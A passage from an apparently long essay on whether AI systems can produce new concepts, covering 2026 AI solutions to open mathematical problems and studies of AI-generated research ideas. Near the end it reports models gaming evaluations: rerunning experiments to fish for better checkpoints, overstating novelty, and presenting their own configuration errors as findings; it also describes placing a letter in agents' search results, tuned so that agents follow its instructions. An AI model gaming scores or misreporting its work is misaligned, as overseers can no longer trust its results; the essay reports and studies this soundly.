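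Most of these systems never change the model's weights, so what they learn is stored only in the programs they save. TTT-Discover, another recent system, adapts the weights to the problem while it searches. This is closer to what Byrnes means by continual learning, but the system still depends on a score.

### Work that no program can score

Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search both move a model furthest from human text where a program can check the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make a task checkable if they can. Where they can't, they usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The first model no longer has to write as people do, but its score still depends on what people recognise as good, and it can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

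Training on checkable problems might still help with other work. Breaking a problem into parts and noticing and fixing errors are useful in almost any research, so a model that learns these habits in mathematics could apply them to an argument about scheming. Yang found that models trained mostly on mathematics also became more reliable at physics, with an average gain of about three percentage points among the 16 whose base models already finished their answers.

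Physics answers are checkable too. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the larger jump to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems or requests each, then had another language model compare their answers to open-ended requests with reference answers:

| Training | Score on a mathematics test | Share of open-ended comparisons won |
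|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with a program checking answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Mathematics training carried over to conversation, but it achieved less than half of what training on conversation did. More checkable questions didn't close the gap, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many won only 30.3% of its comparisons. Training on conversation, however, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. For skills that programs cannot score, a good judge may therefore matter more than additional problems with known answers.

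Transfer is also unpredictable. Cheng and colleagues trained two different models on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a model can learn the intended strategy for its training task and then fall back on a brittle one when the domain changes.

None of these experiments measured performance on research. A judge's preference for one reply over another is weak evidence of whether a novel argument is sound, and some of the improvement in conversation may have come just from teaching a raw pretrained model to answer requests properly.

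Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of a model's ideas. Cheng and colleagues counted the different strategies a model used in up to 16 answers to the same question and found that the average fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after this training. One working strategy is enough when the answer can be checked, but in conceptual research nobody can be sure which approach is right, so a model that considers fewer approaches may be less useful even if it reasons more reliably.

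## What AI solutions to open mathematical problems show

The first two premises of the sceptical argument together imply that today's models can only recombine ideas. Mathematics is the best place to test this, because AI systems solved many open problems in 2026 and mathematicians have studied some of the solutions closely. A new concept in one of these proofs would show that at least one of the premises is false, which would defeat the argument because it needs both. It would not show that a pure imitator could have found the concept, because leading models are also trained with reinforcement learning.

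To count as a conceptual breakthrough, a solution also has to meet the three criteria of a new concept, reach and uptake by others.

### How many problems AI has solved

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in about six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI systems do not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples.

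Counting mentions favours problems that have a name, have been open for a long time and belong to fields where people publish a lot. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead uses language models to compare problems two at a time for importance, taking into account fame and reach across fields, and a statistical model to turn the comparisons into a ranking. Neither list can include a question that nobody has asked yet, so neither would show that an AI system had founded a new theory.

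The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, also warns that much of the public evidence omits the number of attempts and the amount of human help. He cites a controlled test by the First Proof project as an exception. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions had never been online, so the four AI systems tested could not have memorised the answers. For seven of the ten problems, expert referees judged at least one AI solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. The cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

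### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, a point far from the edge has four others at distance 1. But it has 12 at distance 5, because $25 = 5^2+0^2 = 3^2+4^2$, and 16 at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because $65 = 1^2+8^2 = 4^2+7^2$. Shrinking the grid until one of these popular distances equals 1 therefore gives more unit distances. By choosing the distance well, Erdős obtained at least

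$$n^{\,1+c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $c$ is a constant. The exponent sinks towards 1 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture by finding arrangements of $n$ points in the plane, for arbitrarily large $n$, with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs exactly one unit apart, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified proof and the reflections of nine mathematicians. In the paper's explicit example, $\delta$ is only about $6\times10^{-38}$, but any fixed positive value is enough to disprove the conjecture.

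The idea starts by treating the grid points as complex numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. Mathematicians know many other number systems of this kind, called number fields. Each has a degree, the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its numbers (two for $a+bi$). The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one such system and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that every choice of system gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a different system would help. The model instead kept the size of the points within a fixed limit and let the degree grow. Points in a system of high degree lie in a space of many dimensions, and the construction ends by projecting them onto the plane.

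Most parts of the proof were already known. The number systems of growing degree come from work by Golod and Shafarevich, and the method for finding many numbers of absolute value 1 resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already published a stronger version of one of the model's steps. Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree as new, although coding theorists had used similar systems on problems that involve many dimensions from the start.

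The nine mathematicians differ over how much originality this took. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's, and notes that it brings no powerful new geometric tools. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields. He considered increasing the degree but found this "very scary", because it is hard to keep track of everything that changes. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in about the time spent studying it, if the group had been given any reason to look for one.

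Timothy Gowers proposed a way to put a number on this kind of difficulty. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof in time $t$ after receiving hints that take $k$ bits to write down. Someone without the hints can try all possible ones, so the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

With 10 bits there are about a thousand possibilities to try, and with 40 bits about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. An expert could then generalise the grid with little help, and a further hint would be to try number fields of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short. He suspects that an earlier proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, which solved a related Erdős problem, would need a much longer list because it relied on several surprising ideas. If so, AI systems would have an advantage where a proof needs only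 a few hints but people find them implausible or do not know the relevant field.

A later experiment, described in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), fits this view. A group of agents, all running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, worked on the problem for 15 rounds and wrote a 22-page draft with the same central structure. If a second system can reach an idea by persistence, the idea was probably not far from the existing literature.

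People posed the question and did much of the work of understanding and simplifying the proof. The model produced its proof in one attempt, and Sawin then noticed that a simpler choice of prime numbers would work. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that researchers adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. However, Sawin found serious obstacles to extending it to two closely related problems.

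### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that move points using only addition and multiplication of their coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. Where it is not zero, the map can be reversed near that point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can reverse the whole map.

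In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the map, which sends $(x,y,z)$ to $(f_1,f_2,f_3)$:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
f_2 &= y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
f_3 &= 2x-3x^2y-x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Anyone can check this by arithmetic. At the second point, for instance, $f_3 = 2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0$. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point to three. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

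*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question. The formulas don't show why such a map should exist, and people supplied the explanation. Four days after the announcement, a mathematician named Speyer showed that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Several tangent lines can pass through one point, which is roughly how several inputs can share an output. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) generalises this mechanism to produce counterexamples in every dimension above two. Gao credits the main idea to himself and says Claude helped with the proofs.

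Arno van den Essen had worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985 and could not tell how anyone had found the counterexample. He then worked out a way to find one using only very elementary mathematics (van den Essen, 2026, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). He already knew that a counterexample existed, which makes the search much easier. Still, his method suggests that mathematicians had not needed a new concept to find one.

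The counterexample did lead to new questions. *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over $\mathbb{C}^n$ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) studies what happens when the numbers in such a map can vary. In another case, a person saw that it was worth asking whether a related conjecture, the Gaussian Moments Conjecture, might have a small counterexample too. The person told ChatGPT that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked it this question. ChatGPT produced a counterexample in four variables, as *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) recounts, and Claude reduced it to three.

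### The October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost all of the results came from a single agent given a single prompt.

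The most prominent result concerned prime numbers. If each number $x$ had a probability of $1/\ln x$ of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, a difference of 129. The Riemann hypothesis implies that for primes up to $n$ this difference is never much larger than $\sqrt n$, which is 1,000 when $n$ is a million. OpenAI's model proved a weaker limit of roughly $n^{7/8}$. For $n = 10^{24}$, that allows a difference of about $10^{21}$, while the Riemann hypothesis allows about $10^{12}$.

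Nobody had proved a limit of this kind with any exponent below 1. The number theorist Frank Calegari called this a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". The proof includes a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing the multiples of various primes. Yet according to the paper, its contribution is to make two existing methods compatible, and one commentator quoted by Leech and colleagues saw "nothing much" original in it. Four other papers in the release already cite the paper.

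Another result concerned equations such as $y^2=x^3-2$, which has the solution $x=3$, $y=5$. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They could not settle the same question for fractions because nobody had found a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers from the fractions. The model proved that no algorithm exists for fractions either, without needing such a formula. This was a real change of approach, although the question and its vocabulary stayed the same.

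In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two problems "deeply creative". He recognised a favourite technique of his in both, though the problems "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time.

Here the AI applied an existing concept much more widely but did not introduce a new one, so a sceptic could cite the same reaction as evidence of recombination. The technique was Sauer's. Sauer and a colleague had used it on one question about curvature, and the model recognised that it also applied to two very different ones. The study of film analogies found that people have difficulty making such connections when only the underlying structure matches.

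In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do "all sorts of new things" with the clever ideas in these papers once they understand them. Testing that prediction will take more than two months.

### VP ≠ VNP

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson recounted in the post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. A table of numbers with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ has determinant $ad-bc$ and permanent $ad+bc$. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about $2.4\times10^{18}$ products, some of which have minus signs in the determinant. Those signs make possible a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. Researchers suspected that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

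OpenAI's version gives a specific bound, which *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) reports. For a table with $m$ rows and columns, the number of steps grows at least as fast as

$$\exp\!\left(c\left(\frac{\log m}{\log\log m}\right)^{2}\right)$$

for some positive constant $c$. Any fixed power $m^k$ equals $\exp(k\log m)$, and the exponent in the bound eventually exceeds $k\log m$ whatever $k$ is. So no polynomial number of steps is enough.

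Other researchers used related AI results almost immediately. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* uses another theorem, which it credits to OpenAI, to speed up a counting method. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) starts from an algorithm by OpenAI and Anthropic and points out that the algorithm already yields a lower bound "beyond the reach of all previous techniques". Its authors also made substantial use of AI tools. This is good evidence that researchers are using the AI results, but they can build on a theorem without adopting any new concept from its proof. By early December, they had had less than two weeks to study the proof of VP ≠ VNP itself.

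### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked with Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof covers a generalised version of the hypothesis and consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that the Lean community certified the proof within a day, although no person had read it through. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

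People began working to change that at once. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude's help, rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, 1/58 of its original length. Michael Rubinstein directed several models in writing a 265-page explanation. Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account with Claude that lists the steps still taken on trust. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to related hypotheses about families of number fields, assuming three published theorems.

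The proof may contain new concepts, but nobody can yet identify them. Alpöge concludes from it that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and he takes any real difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment".

### The results against the three criteria

| Result | New concept | Reach beyond the problem | Uptake by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | A new construction, described in existing terms | Another conjecture, but not two close relatives | Within a week |
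| Jacobian conjecture | None from the AI; people found the tangent-line mechanism | Higher dimensions and a related conjecture | Within days |
| Limit on errors in counting primes | A new sieve that joins existing methods | Other problems in the same release | Mostly in OpenAI's own papers so far |
| VP ≠ VNP | Not yet clear | Not yet clear for the proof's ideas | Within days, for the bound |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not yet clear | Related number fields | Within ten days |

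The five results show much more evidence of uptake than of new concepts. In none of them did an AI system clearly introduce a definition that mathematicians now use. The closest candidates, the growing-degree construction and the sieve, are techniques. A technique can become a concept if people find enough uses for it, as happened with Kekulé's ring, and a few months is too short a time to rule this out.

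The second premise is still weak in its broad form. If recombination can settle problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, then "only recombining" is a much weaker limit than sceptics supposed in 2025. The strict form says that models cannot change the concepts they work with, and the results that mathematicians have studied most closely do not refute it. In Wiggins's terms, those results came from a better method of search under mostly unchanged rules.

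Gowers's views from May also need updating. He was relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by luck but could not easily imagine it finding a proof that needed a major new idea. Most of the October results are general proofs. That alone doesn't show that they contain major ideas, since a proof can take less ingenuity than a counterexample. But lucky counterexamples can no longer explain most of the results, and Gowers had already bet that AI would soon solve problems whose solutions are hard to dismiss.

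### Proof and understanding

Some critics think results like the Riemann proof should not count as mathematical achievements at all. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can grasp, share and learn from. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to understand the ideas that made it true. A formal proof that only a computer can follow gives certainty without that understanding.

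DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and call the October release "industrial pollution". They have argued since 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and generalising it. This process depends on scarce human attention, and hundreds of dense papers at once use it up.

Tao accepts much of this but distinguishes finding a proof from the stages that follow. Others must verify the proof, explain it clearly, absorb it into their own work and finally fit it into the standard theory of the field. At that last stage a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this stage the most valuable and the hardest for AI tools to speed up. He would treat a proof that no person can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

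These objections are good reasons not to treat a solved problem as the end of the work. They are weaker evidence that AI cannot have new ideas, because a proof may contain an idea that no reader has yet extracted. Readability doesn't guarantee value either. A rival 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written entirely by a person, relied on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. About ninety people and their coding agents established this by translating the proof into Lean.

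Understanding does matter for the standard used here, since others must be able to build on a conceptual breakthrough. AI systems may also do much of the extracting. The shorter Riemann proof and its explanations suggest that they can help, though cutting 17 million lines to 300,000 is still a long way from finding the right proof. Tao's complaint that AI-written mathematics dwells on trivialities and hurries past the most novel steps is serious here, because those steps are where a new concept would appear.

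### Solving, asking and founding

In all five cases, people had posed the problem before the AI solved it. Daniel Litt, another of the nine who assessed the unit distance proof, observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics came from going through long lists of problems and solving some of them. A human mathematician usually picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. In Litt's field, many people work on "programs", which are long efforts to build a theory, and in May he thought AI had had little effect there. After the October release, Nicholas Williams wrote that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be.

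Someone solving a stated problem starts out knowing which objects matter, what would count as success and that other people will care, all of which the founder of a theory has to establish. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems as "shockingly easy" to prove once the preliminaries are right. Someone counting solved problems would credit the easy proof and not the preliminaries.

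*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) similarly criticizes Tao's stages for starting only once there is a claim to prove. None of the stages covers the step Alan Turing took in 1936, when he noticed that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could itself be a mathematical object. Much of computer science grew out of that step.

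Turing's case also shows that solving and founding can overlap. He was working on a problem posed by David Hilbert, who had asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given mathematical statement is provable. To show that none exists, Turing had to define what a mechanical procedure is, and the definition proved more important than the answer. An AI system that keeps solving harder problems may also have to introduce new concepts, even if nobody asks for them. Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at formulating definitions, building theories and asking interesting questions. The Riemann proof is a natural place to look for early signs of this, because an argument of that length almost certainly defines many intermediate objects. Mathematicians would have to check whether any of them is useful outside the proof.

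## How original AI-generated research ideas are

People had already posed the problems that AI systems solved in 2026. In most research, someone first has to decide what to study, and alignment has few lists of well-posed problems. The most careful studies of AI-generated research ideas used models that are now old, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to judge an idea than of what current models can do.

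### Blind ratings of proposals

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 104 natural language processing researchers. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as coding, safety or factual accuracy. Seventy-nine, including some of the writers, rated proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

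The AI proposals came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, the system looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then put every proposal, human or AI, into the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the AI ones were right half the time.

Reviewers gave the AI proposals an average novelty score of 5.64 and the human ones 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in three tests. When one of the researchers picked the AI ideas by hand, their average novelty score rose to 5.81. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

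The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people. They had ten days, and 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot. On average, they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the AI's ideas were being compared with their typical work. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas belonged near the top or the bottom 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. An average over hundreds of reviews can still be informative, but the score of any single idea is not very reliable.

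A novelty rating measures how unfamiliar an idea seems to someone who knows part of the literature. An idea may seem unfamiliar because it is new, because the reviewer hasn't read the paper it came from, or because other researchers thought of it and decided it wasn't worth trying. In Simonton's formula, creativity also depends on how useful the idea turns out to be, which reviewers of a proposal mostly have to guess. In this study, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so an unfamiliar idea could score well even if nobody could carry it out.

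### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers a proposal from the earlier study. Nineteen of the proposals came from people and 24 from AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours writing the code, running the experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing which ideas came from AI.

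| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and the AI ideas lost their lead. They also finished below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so the study is only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

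People who read a proposal often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or had not been compared with an obvious alternative. The AI proposals also tended to be too ambitious for a three-month project. Six called for people to evaluate a model's output, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects did not change the result.

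Even the AI ideas' novelty score fell by a full point after the ideas were tested, although running an experiment cannot change what earlier researchers have published. The human ideas' novelty score did not change, so stricter reviewing overall does not explain the drop. Reviewers probably rated the AI proposals as more novel partly because they sounded promising. The early ratings also predicted the later ones poorly. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting as proposals tended to be less exciting once someone had carried them out.

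All the ideas were about prompting, and the rules did not let researchers change the method, which is how they normally fix a weak idea. Ideas from a current model might do much better, but reviewers would find it just as hard to tell from a proposal which ones would work.

### Borrowed ideas

In 80 of the 298 reviews in the 2024 study, reviewers linked to an existing paper to argue that the proposal was not new. They had about half an hour for each proposal and many other things to assess. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the originals. The experts concluded that 24% of the 50 documents either paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one.

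That result also comes from older models. It shows that blind novelty ratings are too generous when nobody has searched for the source. The other 76% were not necessarily original, since an expert can miss a source. In mathematics, a borrowed technique can still produce a new theorem, but a proposal that paraphrases a published method adds nothing unless someone applies the method to a new problem.

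### Similar ideas from different models

Generating more ideas helps only if they differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of its earlier ideas and included an instruction not to repeat them. The share of new ideas kept falling as it wrote more.

Using several models helps less than one might expect, because different models give similar answers to open-ended questions. Liwei Jiang and colleagues called this similarity an "artificial hivemind". Schapiro and colleagues measured it in recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, by giving them pairs of unrelated things and asking them to invent something new. Given a blue whale and a mattress, one model compared barnacles on a whale's skin to dust mites in a mattress cover, and adapted the vacuum cleaner into a drone that grooms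 whales.

About one in five of the 2,070 such inventions shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair. Such overlap was rare for analogies like the whale drone (2.6%) but common for blends (37.3%), in which a model merges the two things into one. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to overlap as models from different companies.

Blending is the most relevant of these tasks to conceptual breakthroughs, because the model first has to find an abstract description that fits both things. Models managed this only 43% of the time, but once they had a valid description, they described a coherent invention 97% of the time. In one failure, Claude Fable 5.1 was given photosynthesis and bread and proposed a material whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which fits bread but not photosynthesis. The 75 human participants did worse, with 13%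 valid blends. However, the judges were language models, and the participants were members of the public doing an online study, so experienced researchers might do much better.

Schapiro and colleagues did not report a trade-off between originality and usefulness. The models that found more original associations also tended to produce valid blends more often.

AI agents that do safety research also tend to choose the same projects. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, tried to reduce this with a letter that tells agents how to avoid duplicating one another's work. Fantl put a link to the letter in the search results of about 5,300 agents that were looking for a research direction, and revised the letter about 50 times to see which changes made agents more likely to open it and follow its instructions. The same group had earlier found that a short set of instructions in the context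 window can prevent duplication. If so, duplication is one of the easier problems to fix, though agents that choose different projects may still choose poor ones.

### Current models on open-ended research

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and grades them by the standards it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

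The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgement.

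In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch is a single organisation with its own house style, so some of the missing points may reflect its preferences.

Epoch has also tested invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on a graphics processor to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch compared their results with a method that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper neither model had seen.

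GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even this seems to have come from copying methods it already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups overstated how novel the methods were and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them.

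This comparison set two AI attempts against one human paper that had succeeded. That is a demanding test, because many researchers who try to improve training fail, and most of their failed attempts go unpublished. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper also failed to match its results, so part of the difficulty was in carrying out the idea rather than thinking of it.

Choosing research questions may be a separate weakness. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also cite analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Both findings can be true if those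 analyses mainly measure how well AI chooses the next experiment within a project, which is a narrower decision than choosing the project.

### How much human direction helps

"Autoresearch" is research that AI agents carry out from start to finish. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta and several universities tested how much such agents gain from human direction. They had an agent create benchmarks, which are sets of test problems, for other research agents. This task is more open-ended than improving a score, because the agent has to decide what is worth measuring and how. A benchmark is of little use if every model passes it or if it is impossible, so language-model judges checked each version for fairness and usefulness.

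The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, revised its benchmark ten times. With no human direction, it ended up with one on which it scored 90 out of 100 itself, and on which Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the revisions, scored 98. People then asked for a benchmark on whether the authors of a paper had answered a reviewer's criticism:

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
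| None (the agent chose its own topic) | 90 | 98 |
| One sentence saying what to measure | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| A detailed plan and selected sources | 43.5 | 65.9 |

A second benchmark tested whether a model could avoid proposing research directions that had already failed. The detailed plan made less difference on this benchmark, lowering Claude Opus 5's score from 90.7 to 84.4. The judges criticised one draft for including notes that gave away the answers, and another for relying on programming errors so well known that models had probably memorised the fixes.

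Li and colleagues conclude that human input still matters most when the idea is being formed. The evidence is thin because the condition without human direction was a single run on a different topic. The detailed plan also came with hand-picked source material, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the human's idea. But the large difference in results between one sentence of direction and a detailed plan fits Africa's view that the hard part of alignment research is turning a vague worry into a precise question. Li and colleagues expect the value of human direction to change as models improve.

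### Many weak ideas and a few excellent ones

Researchers can discard bad ideas, so a source of ideas that are poor on average may still be valuable if some are excellent and someone can find them. Suppose the quality of a model's ideas follows a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A judge rates $n$ independent ideas and keeps the one with the highest rating. If the ratings also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$ with quality, the expected quality of that idea is

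$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

Here $m_n$ is how far the best of $n$ draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 2.75 for 200 ideas and 3.6 for 4,000. Now suppose that a model's ideas average 4 out of 10 and people's average 5, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The expected quality of the model's chosen idea is then:

| | Perfect judge ($\rho = 1$) | Fair judge ($\rho = 0.5$) | Poor judge ($\rho = 0.2$) |
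|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ideas | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 4,000 ideas | 7.6 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

A perfect judge picks an idea far above the human average from the weaker source, but a poor judge's pick falls below that average even with 4,000 ideas to choose from. Generating twenty times as many ideas improves the poor judge's pick by less than 0.2 points, while replacing the poor judge with a fair one improves it by about 0.8 points with no extra ideas. A model that repeats itself may also write 4,000 ideas but have only as many distinct ones as the first row of the table.

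In mathematics, a proof checker can determine almost perfectly whether a proof is correct. OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it tried for the October release, yet the release contained hundreds of new results. Research proposals have no such check. In the 2024 study, the best language-model judge agreed with human reviewers 53% of the time, close to chance, and the reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites later evidence that AI-written reviews of papers put too much weight on technical validity and too little on novelty. A judge with that bias would tend to reject the unusual ideas that make a large search worthwhile.

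The search also has to reach different kinds of ideas. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that separate runs of the same research agent often get stuck at quite different scores, even with much more computing time. Each run seems to settle into an "idea basin", a small region of similar solutions. Papailiopoulos proposes copying the agent's files to several new runs at regular intervals, starting each with an empty conversation history, and continuing from the run that scores best.

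On 13 research and engineering tasks, this method did 66% better than one long run and 44% better than the best of several independent runs, with the same amount of computing. So taking the best of several independent runs improved on the single run by only about 15%. An agent can apparently benefit from keeping its work but discarding the reasoning behind it. But the method needs a score to decide which run to continue, so it would be hard to use on a question such as how likely a model is to be scheming.

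### Discovery rates across fields

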